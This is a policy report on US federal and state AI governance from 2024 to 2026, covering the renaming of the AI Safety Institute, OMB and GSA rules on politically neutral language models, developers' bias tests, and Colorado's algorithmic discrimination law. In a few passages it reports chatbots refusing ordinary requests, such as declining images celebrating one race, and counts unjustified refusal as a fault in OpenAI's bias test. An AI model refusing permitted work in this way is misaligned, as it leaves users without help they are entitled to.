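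| International Network of AI Safety Institutes; International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025 | Ten members cooperating on "AI safety" | The same ten members, working on shared evaluation methods, with Britain as coordinator |

### A new label or a narrower job?

The lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed CAISI as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

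The institute's record supports the idea of continuity. In NIST's announcement of the institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, director Elizabeth Kelly spoke of advancing "the science of AI safety". But when the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year, they looked mainly at biology, cyberattacks and the models' ability to write software. Most of that falls under Lutnick's "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A company with a testing agreement might have noticed little change other than the institute's name.

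Carvão and colleagues considered the change a real narrowing. They wrote that security tests are well documented and measurable, while "safety" implies a broader commitment that includes long-term risks. They also examined 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI policy and found that close to 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. OpenAI, by contrast, had suggested turning the institute into a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. Lutnick's description of CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" resembles this proposal.

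The word "demonstrable" partly supports their worry. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack by having it attempt one. They have more trouble demonstrating that a future model might escape human control, and a cautious official could decide not to study that risk. The phrase "such as" leaves room to study it, but Lutnick's statement does not require it, whereas Kyle had at least named the risk in his letter.

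CAISI's job also grew in some ways. It now had to assess the state of international competition in AI and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Because the same agency measures AI risks and argues against other countries' rules about them, foreign regulators have a reason to check its measurements, though this doesn't mean the measurements are wrong.

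Some of the work that critics had attacked as "information integrity" came back as a defense against foreign influence. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of the performance and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. This required someone in the government to decide which political claims were misleading, which is what opponents of "misinformation" research had objected to. One reply is that CAISI was examining a foreign government's propaganda rather than Americans' opinions.

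### "Measurement" replaces "safety" abroad

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in November 2024 to open "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to its mission statement (2024). A year later, its members met in San Diego and removed the phrase "AI safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as keeping up with the technology's development. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still used the word "trust", saying that the network would "make trust the foundation of progress".

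"Measurement" is easier to agree on because the term does not specify what to measure. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that an evaluation should have a clear objective, be repeatable by others, and include the uncertainty of its results. They also want evaluators to consider different languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. But the members left open whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. A safety institute would presumably need a risk model, but a measurement institute can do without one, since it might only be scoring a model on a public benchmark.

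NIST renamed its AI consortium on May 29, 2026, to emphasize innovation and adoption. The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had shared no records of its meetings or achievements. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much safety work the old consortium did, or how much of it ended.

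The task groups do not match the rhetoric very well. NIST restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another group, with "Bias Effects" in its name, will look for remedies for "misinformation", leaked information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It is working with IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. NIST seems free to study misinformation when it could mislead government analysts, for whom relying on a false summary is a practical problem whatever the politics of the word.

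### The Action Plan edits the risk framework

On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which Order 14179 had required. The plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

The instruction would change less of the framework than its political prominence suggests. The clearest target is a heading in the "govern" function that gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risk. Another possible target is an item on the environmental impact of training models. Most of NIST's discussion of misinformation is in the separate Generative AI Profile of 2024. The White House did not tell NIST to remove "safety", "fairness" or "harmful bias". NIST could not easily have removed them anyway, because Congress requires the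 framework to define safety, fairness and bias. The statute does not list misinformation, diversity or climate change, so the administration could remove them without Congress.

Supporters of the deletions can argue that a technical framework should not take sides on contested social policy, and that a company can manage risk well without a diversity program. The practical objection is that a developer whose testers all have similar backgrounds may miss faults that affect other people, and one that never considers false output may sell a chatbot that invents medical advice. Because the framework was voluntary, companies can keep the old checks after the text changes, but a compliance officer who wants a budget for them can no longer cite the government's list.

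NIST had not finished the revision by August 2026, more than a year after the plan. Its website still carried the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) under a notice that a revised version was "in progress". Meanwhile, in July, NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

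NIST can change its vocabulary within a few months. Trump told agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", and on November 9 NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against "SI systems" and ways to limit them. By December 1, the topic menu on NIST's *Search Publications* page listed "Super intelligence" and had no entry for artificial intelligence. The draft covers the same kind of security work NIST had been doing on AI.

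### "High-impact AI" in the budget office's memos

On April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline in Order 14179, OMB replaced memo M-24-10 with M-25-21. It merged "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact AI". A system belongs there if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

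- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and similar programs
- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB's replacement for M-24-10 no longer covers the climate and the environment. It keeps most of the rest, including the presumption that an agency needs safeguards when it uses AI to block or hide protected speech. OMB also kept some of the old vocabulary, telling agencies to use AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" and including "fairness" in its definition of risk. Weeks earlier, NIST had reportedly removed "AI fairness" from its partners' terms.

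The new memo has seven minimum practices, all of which apply to every high-impact use. M-24-10 had reserved several protections for rights-impacting AI.

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In real-world conditions | Kept, with a plan to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Required; agencies should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks | Kept, with a cost analysis and an official's signature accepting the risk; the balancing rule is gone |
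| Independent review | Required | Kept, within the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Kept, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Training for operators | Required | Kept |
| Human oversight | Required, with a fail-safe if people cannot step in at once | Kept, with a fail-safe when practicable |
| Human review and appeals | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Extended to all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
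| Public consultation | Agencies consult affected communities | Agencies offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Differences between demographic groups | Agencies test for them and reduce harmful ones | Cut as a separate test; agencies must still assess effects on civil rights |
| Notice to the people affected | Required for contact with the AI and for adverse decisions | Cut |
| Choice of a human instead | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Cut, except that people can opt out of pilots when possible |

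Both memos presume that an agency needs safeguards when it uses a model to flag benefit claims as possible fraud. M-24-10 required the agency to check whether the model performed worse for some racial groups, and to tell claimants when the model contributed to a denial. M-25-21 still requires the agency to test the model and to offer an appeal when appropriate, but does not require it to compare results across racial groups or disclose the use of AI. A claimant who does not know that a model was involved can still appeal, but is unlikely to ask whether the model was wrong.

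M-25-21 lets a chief AI officer waive any of the practices, as M-24-10 already did, and keeps the same test for doing so. Agencies must still publish summaries of their waivers where the law allows.

OMB did loosen the requirements in other ways. Pilot programs are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. Agencies can also take a use off the presumed list more easily. M-24-10 required the chief AI officer to make that decision personally, base it on a documented risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days. Under the new memo, another official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the paperwork only if it asks. The new memo also gave agencies a year to document their compliance, although the old deadline had passed four months earlier.

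Observers mostly saw continuity. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the new memos "share the same DNA" as Biden's, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told IAPP that the memos refined what was already in place. The White House stressed the difference, describing chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" in a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk. Both descriptions are fair, because OMB kept most of the procedure but cut mainly the parts that dealt with group disparities or kept the public informed.

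M-25-22, the companion memo on purchasing, replaced Biden's M-24-18 and affected companies through their federal contracts. In it, OMB told agencies to favor American AI and to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without the agency's consent. OMB did not yet ask vendors to show that their models were ideologically neutral.

### What developers could stop reporting

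The largest change for frontier developers was the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which happened before any agency changed its name. It ended Biden's requirement that companies report large training runs and computing clusters to the federal government. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

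The voluntary arrangements continued. Developers could still give CAISI early access to their models, and several signed new testing agreements in 2026. They could also stay in NIST's consortium, follow its risk framework and publish their own safety policies, though California began requiring some of that publication in January 2026.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had all signed up to help the institute by early 2024, but Elon Musk's company xAI had not, according to Fortune. Biden's order would still have required xAI to report any model above the computing threshold. After Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the government could no longer use it to require reports from companies that had not joined the institute's work.

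## 2025 to 2026: "bias" comes to mean ideology in federal purchasing

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It made political neutrality a condition of selling large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to federal agencies. Six months earlier, Trump had called for AI "free from ideological bias" without defining the phrase. In the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), he named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the worst sources of such bias. According to the order, DEI in AI includes:

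- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model represents races or sexes in its outputs
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex

"Unconscious bias" means treating groups unequally without realizing it. Civil-rights advocates cite it as a reason to check decisions for bias, while Trump listed it among the ideas that make a model biased. Only the last item on his list matches the older legal meaning of "bias", unlawful discrimination, which several states were trying to regulate in AI.

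Trump gave three examples of the problem. The first was recognizably Google's Gemini and its pictures of the founders. The second model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and the third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. These anecdotes show that developers can build in odd priorities, but not how often this happens or whether it affects the work agencies mostly want from a model, such as summarizing documents.

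The order directs agency heads to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI".

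The second principle also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A model can therefore write a one-sided speech in favor of tariffs if a press officer asks for one. A developer may not secretly train the model to favor tariffs, but it has a much better defense if it tells users about the preference. Trump instructed OMB to let vendors show this openness by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), specifications, evaluations or other documents, which made the rule much more about documentation and less about ideology.

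The order requires each new LLM contract to mandate compliance with the principles. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor failed to fix a breach within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of decommissioning the model. Agencies also had to add these terms to existing contracts where practicable. Only the government can enforce them, because the order gives outsiders no right to sue.

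### OMB asks for documents

OMB director Russell Vought issued the guidance, memo M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) reuses the phrase "public trust" from Trump's 2019 order. "Woke" appears in the memo only in the name of the 2025 order it implements, and the memo restates that order's second principle without the words "such as DEI".

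The memo covers any LLM that an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It exempts national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The rules are optional for models obtained under a free, open-source license, but agencies should check such models before using them. The memo also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.

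When an agency invites bids for an LLM, it must request at least four things from each vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, setting out what the developer allows and forbids
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an inbox

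A large developer will normally have most of this already. The agency then decides whether its planned use calls for more, and Vought suggested that models serving the public might. At this enhanced level, an agency can ask what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling information that is contradictory or open to interpretation, and which outputs the filters block. It can also request the methods and results of bias tests, and details of any controls that let the agency adjust the model or see its sources. A reseller may have to disclose its own changes to the model.

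Two items on the enhanced list are less obviously connected to neutrality. Agencies can ask about training done outside the United States and about changes made to comply with foreign regulations. A developer that adjusted its model for European law might therefore have to explain the adjustment to an American agency.

Vought told agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Weights are among a company's most valuable secrets, and an official could not determine a model's political leanings by reading billions of numbers. He also told agencies to consider what a vendor can realistically know, because a reseller may depend on the developer for nearly all the information in the file.

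Agencies must state in the contract which of these requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The label may also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly lie to get paid, but only if the lie is material. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a contract's label does not settle whether a lie is material, although courts can consider it. A careless vendor could therefore face more risk from a false statement about a bias test than from a biased model.

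The contract rules applied to new solicitations immediately. Agencies were to amend existing contracts, where practicable, before exercising any option to extend them. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a process for reporting outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Agencies must determine whether a model complies, which they do mainly by reading what the vendor sends. Vought set no required test or minimum score. He noted that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

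### The General Services Administration drafts a clause three times

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use, so its terms can apply to many vendors. It released its first draft of an AI clause on March 6, 2026, just after the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic, as the law firm Burr & Forman noted in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

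GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was in some ways harsher than Trump's order. It repeated the ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments but omitted the exception for judgments that users request or can readily see. It also gave vendors no time to correct a breach before they became liable for decommissioning costs. Vendors had to document a model's "known biases", and GSA's examples were commercial, political and personal considerations, advertising, endorsements and corrupt interests. The list was not exhaustive, but it did not include discrimination against a protected group.

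Companies objected, and GSA published a second draft on June 17. It dropped the reference to DEI but would have held contractors to a stricter duty, to "ensure" compliance rather than make "commercial efforts" to achieve it (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA issued a third version in late September, which took effect on October 19.

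| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, except in common products or incidental uses | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows the principles | Ensure that it follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make it prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
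| Ideological judgments | No intentional encoding | No intentional embedding, whether by training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other means | Ban removed |
| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | At any time, but it must explain a finding it uses against the vendor | Right to run automated tests kept |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
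| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor pays up to a cap, if it fails to fix a breach after written notice | Vendor pays up to 25 percent of the affected order |

The June protections were a response to complaints about the first draft. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA promised at the same time that contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. But Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) observed that GSA still went to "great length" to define the principles.

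The third version keeps little of that. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. The remainder of the vendor's main duty comes almost entirely from the truth-seeking principle. Neutrality remains mainly in the government's right to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", as well as for bias, truthfulness and safety. Vendors must also supply documentation and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

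GSA could not drop the principles altogether because Trump's order still binds agencies. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and said they reflect how unworkable the requirement is, "both technically and contractually". An agency that wants the full wording can presumably still write it into its own order, as OMB expects in its memo.

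The clause is a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its regulations for a whole category of contracts without finishing a formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA withdraws or codifies it, and codifying it will require another round of public comment. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reported that GSA planned to include the clause in a November 6 update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.

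### Whether the government should buy only neutral models

Supporters of the order base their case on the government's position as a customer. Trump wrote that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. A citizen who asks an agency's chatbot about a benefit will reasonably take the answer as the government's own. If a developer has secretly tuned that chatbot to favor one party, taxpayers are paying for propaganda. If Google had disclosed its instructions to Gemini, an agency might also have spotted the problem before the pictures appeared.

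One weakness of this argument is that the order's only example of dogma is DEI. As written, the neutrality principle applies just as clearly to a model tuned to flatter conservatives, but the officials who enforce it work for a president who has already said which ideology worries him most. Vought and, in June, GSA omitted the example, which made their texts more even-handed, but officials can still follow the order's original emphasis.

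Critics also complained that the words are vague. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that testing models for bias is reasonable but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Officials can reply that contracts often use general words such as "reasonable", and that the parties usually work out what they mean as they go. This reply is fairly good when a vendor can see the complaint and has time to respond. It was weak for the March draft, which would have let the government fail a model on a secret test and charge the vendor for removing the model.

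McSherry was also concerned that officials could label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. Courts have limited this sort of pressure. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that took federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition applied beyond the program the government was funding. By analogy, the government has a stronger case for controlling the version of a model it buys than for controlling what the same company sells to everyone else. The order makes this distinction hard to apply because it covers how a company "developed" its model, and most developers train one model for all their customers. OMB's approach reduces the conflict, because a vendor can write a separate system prompt for the government or disclose its choices without changing the public product.

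Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause still left officials some room to coerce a vendor, but had much less potential for political abuse than the earlier versions. That seems right, because a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy is hard to use against a developer for its opinions. However, a government that can suspend a model at any time can apply pressure without proving a breach.

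The companies complained mostly about control and cost. The June draft drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, said that such firms cannot "guarantee model neutrality". BSA, which represents software companies, said the principles were infeasible to implement and wanted the clause limited to LLM developers. These commenters had an obvious interest in fewer obligations, but their point about resellers is sound, and OMB had made much the same point in December.

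### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political slant

A contractor could not guarantee that even its own model was neutral without an agreed way to measure neutrality. Two of the largest developers published tests for it in the months between Trump's order and OMB's memo.

OpenAI's October 2025 test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The prompts on each topic range from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative wording. Another AI model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors, and that faults appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged prompts. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual answers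 showed signs of political bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so that figure is a poor guide to how it handles political questions.

Anthropic's test, from November 2025, consists of 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favor of a policy and the other for an essay against it. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful, and separately counts refusals and acknowledgments of opposing views. The share of pairs that passed as even-handed was:

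| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Companies have since replaced these models, and Anthropic warned that the differences among the top four were very small. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, which might have favored models that write as it does, although two rivals still came out ahead. Anthropic also published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. It found that human graders agreed with one another on only about 85 percent of the answers. OMB's memo later gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of how a vendor might test for bias, which is essentially Anthropic's method.

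In an independent study from May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left on most of the questions, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a slant. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents rated the answers as less slanted.

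These results can all be correct, because the tests measure different things. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides passes Anthropic's test, yet it may still lean left when someone asks it a question. Public perception is a flawed standard because a true answer will look slanted to people who believe something false. If a user asks whether humans are warming the climate, a model that prioritizes "scientific inquiry" will answer yes, and some users will call the answer partisan. Trump's order does not specify which principle should prevail in such a case. An agency could reasonably use all three kinds of test as warnings, but none is good enough to justify terminating a contract on its score alone.

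### A pension chatbot and its file

Suppose a company wants to sell an agency a chatbot that answers the public's questions about federal pensions, under a $4 million order through GSA. The company licenses the underlying LLM from a developer and adds its own system prompt and filters. Because the chatbot will serve the public, the agency requests the enhanced documents.

| Item in the file | Where it comes from | Why the vendor needs it |
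|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Developer | OMB minimum |
| Model card with training summary, risks and test scores | Developer | OMB minimum |
| User guide for the chatbot | Vendor | OMB minimum |
| Inbox for complaints about biased answers | Vendor | OMB minimum |
| System prompts and a list of filtered outputs | Developer and vendor | Agency's enhanced request |
| Bias test results and method | Developer and vendor | Agency's enhanced request |
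| Training abroad and changes for foreign law | Developer | Agency's enhanced request |
| Record of the vendor's own modifications | Vendor | Agency's enhanced request |
| Records of checks on subcontractors that handle government data | Vendor | GSA clause |

To test for bias, the vendor writes 200 pairs of requests, such as one asking for the best arguments in favor of raising the retirement age and another asking for the best arguments against it. Its graders judge the answers to 184 pairs, or 92 percent, to be even-handed. Neither OMB nor GSA has set a passing score, so the contracting officer has to decide whether that is enough. The officer might accept the figure, ask to see the 16 failures, or require a system prompt that tells the chatbot to explain current rules and avoid discussing proposals to change them. If the vendor knowingly reported 98 percent instead, it could face a fraud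 claim.

Six months later, the developer updates its model, and the chatbot starts adding remarks in favor of a higher retirement age to answers about existing benefits. If the change materially increases bias, the GSA clause gives the vendor seven days to report it, and the agency can suspend the chatbot immediately. The vendor cannot retrain a model it does not own, so to fix the problem it will have to rewrite its system prompt, filter the answers or switch to another developer's model. If it refuses and the agency terminates the order for cause, the vendor owes the decommissioning costs up to $1 million, or 25 percent of the order.

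## 2024 to 2026: algorithmic discrimination in state law, and Colorado's repeal

On May 17, 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. While the state prepared to enforce the law, which addressed bias in the civil-rights sense, federal officials were starting to use "bias" to refer to ideology. On May 14, 2026, before the state had enforced any of the law, Polis signed a replacement that leaves out the phrase "algorithmic discrimination" and most of the duties that went with it.

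### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of age, race, sex, disability, limited English or another protected trait. The word "impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, so discrimination could be shown without proving intent. The definition excluded companies' testing of their own systems for discrimination and their use of AI solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

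The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The definition did not depend on computing power, so a simple program that ranked résumés could qualify, and a frontier model was not covered unless it played such a role in one of these decisions.

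Developers and "deployers", the companies that use the systems, both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. California's SB 1047 would have left companies to guess what reasonable care meant. Colorado's act told courts to presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had met the act's more specific requirements, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. For deployers, these included:

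- a risk management program, judged against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a comparable standard
- an impact assessment of each system every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change
- a yearly review to check that the system was not discriminating
- notice to people before a decision and, if it went against them, the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal
- a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination

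Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the first three if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Developers had to tell deployers how they had tested for discrimination and what data they had used. If a developer learned that its system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every known deployer.

The act referred to the latest version of NIST's framework, which the Trump administration later ordered NIST to edit. Colorado had tied part of its civil-rights law to a document that a hostile administration could rewrite, although companies could follow an international standard instead.

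### Two years of second thoughts

In a letter to legislators on the day he signed the act, Polis wrote that discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Federal law, however, already covered some unintentional discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that didn't need one, because the requirement disproportionately excluded Black workers. Congress wrote that principle into employment law in 1991. Polis also worried about a patchwork of state rules, and asked legislators to revise the act before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

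Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's main sponsor, tried to amend it in spring 2025. His bill would have tied the definition of algorithmic discrimination more closely to existing law and loosened several duties, but he could not get business and consumer groups to agree, and the bill died in May. A last-minute attempt to postpone the act also failed. In August, Polis called a special session, mainly about the state budget, and legislators tried again. Talks broke down over whether the company that built a system or the company that used it should pay when it discriminates, and legislators only moved the act's start date to June 30, 2026.

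In March 2026, a working group convened by Polis proposed replacing the duty of care and the impact assessments with requirements for notice, explanations and human review. Rodriguez introduced a bill along these lines on May 1, and both houses had passed it by May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

### Would the law have made models give false answers?

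By then, the Trump administration had made a much more serious charge against the original act than cost or complexity: that it could "force AI models to produce false results", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The charge appeared in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order mostly concerned the federal campaign against state AI laws in general, but Colorado's act was singled out. In it, Trump also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

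The argument is easiest to see in lending. Suppose a bank's model predicts perfectly who will repay a loan, and that 90 of 100 applicants in one group will repay but only 80 of 100 in another. The model approves 90 people from the first group and 80 from the second. To approve 85 from each, the bank would have to refuse five people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to five in the second who will default. It would be deliberately changing ten of the model's 200 answers from right to wrong.

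Real models make mistakes, and computer scientists proved in 2016 that an imperfect model cannot satisfy every common test of fairness at once if two groups repay at different rates. It can be "calibrated", so that a score of 70 percent means a 70 percent chance of repayment in either group, or it can wrongly reject and wrongly accept people at the same rates in each group, but not both. A law that demands equal results will therefore sometimes make models less accurate.

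But Colorado's act prohibited only "unlawful" impact and did not require equal results. Trump's order left out the word "unlawful" when it quoted the definition. Under the usual test in employment law, an employer can keep a practice that harms one group more than another if the practice is related to the job and the business needs it, unless the employer refuses an equally good alternative that does less harm. A bank could defend its accurate model in a similar way.

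A prediction can also fit the data and still be wrong about the person. Amazon built and later abandoned a recruiting tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It had correctly learned a pattern in Amazon's past hiring, but nobody had shown that members of women's chess clubs were worse engineers. Many outputs are not statements of fact at all. A program that invites the top 100 applicants to an interview applies a cutoff that someone chose, and a cutoff of 120 would be no less truthful.

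The critics' argument that companies would overcorrect is stronger. A company often cannot know whether a court will accept its business reasons, and the act required it to guard against risks of discrimination before any court had ruled. A cautious lawyer might well advise shrinking every gap between groups, including gaps the law allows. The act's defenders could answer that a company that had completed the required paperwork already had the presumption of reasonable care, but that presumption could be rebutted, and most companies prefer to avoid that risk.

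### The order against disparate impact

Trump had attacked the underlying theory, disparate-impact liability, eight months before he named Colorado. Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible. He argued that it pushes employers to discriminate by balancing their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The order required agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and the Attorney General to consider whether federal law or the Constitution invalidated state laws that use the theory.

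The order could not repeal the statutes, so workers can still bring disparate-impact suits under the 1991 law. But a federal agency is less likely to investigate for them, which makes state law more important.

Civil-rights advocates consider the theory especially suited to software. A rejected applicant can't compare their result with other applicants' results, but the employer can easily compare pass rates. Intent is also hard to identify when a model learned its rules from data, since its developers may not know what the rules are. Intent was obvious in the case of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case. But an employer whose model learned the same pattern from old hiring records could truthfully say that it never meant to exclude anyone.

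### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to stop the original act. It argued, among other things, that the act violated the First Amendment by controlling how developers design their models and what the models output. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) reports that xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, and that the suit reflected fears that legislators would not amend the act in time.

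The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, apparently its first attempt to have a state AI law struck down since the December order. Harmeet Dhillon, head of its Civil Rights Division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal". As Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department based its case on the Equal Protection Clause, not the First Amendment, and claimed that the act both compelled developers to discriminate and permitted them to discriminate in favor of diversity.

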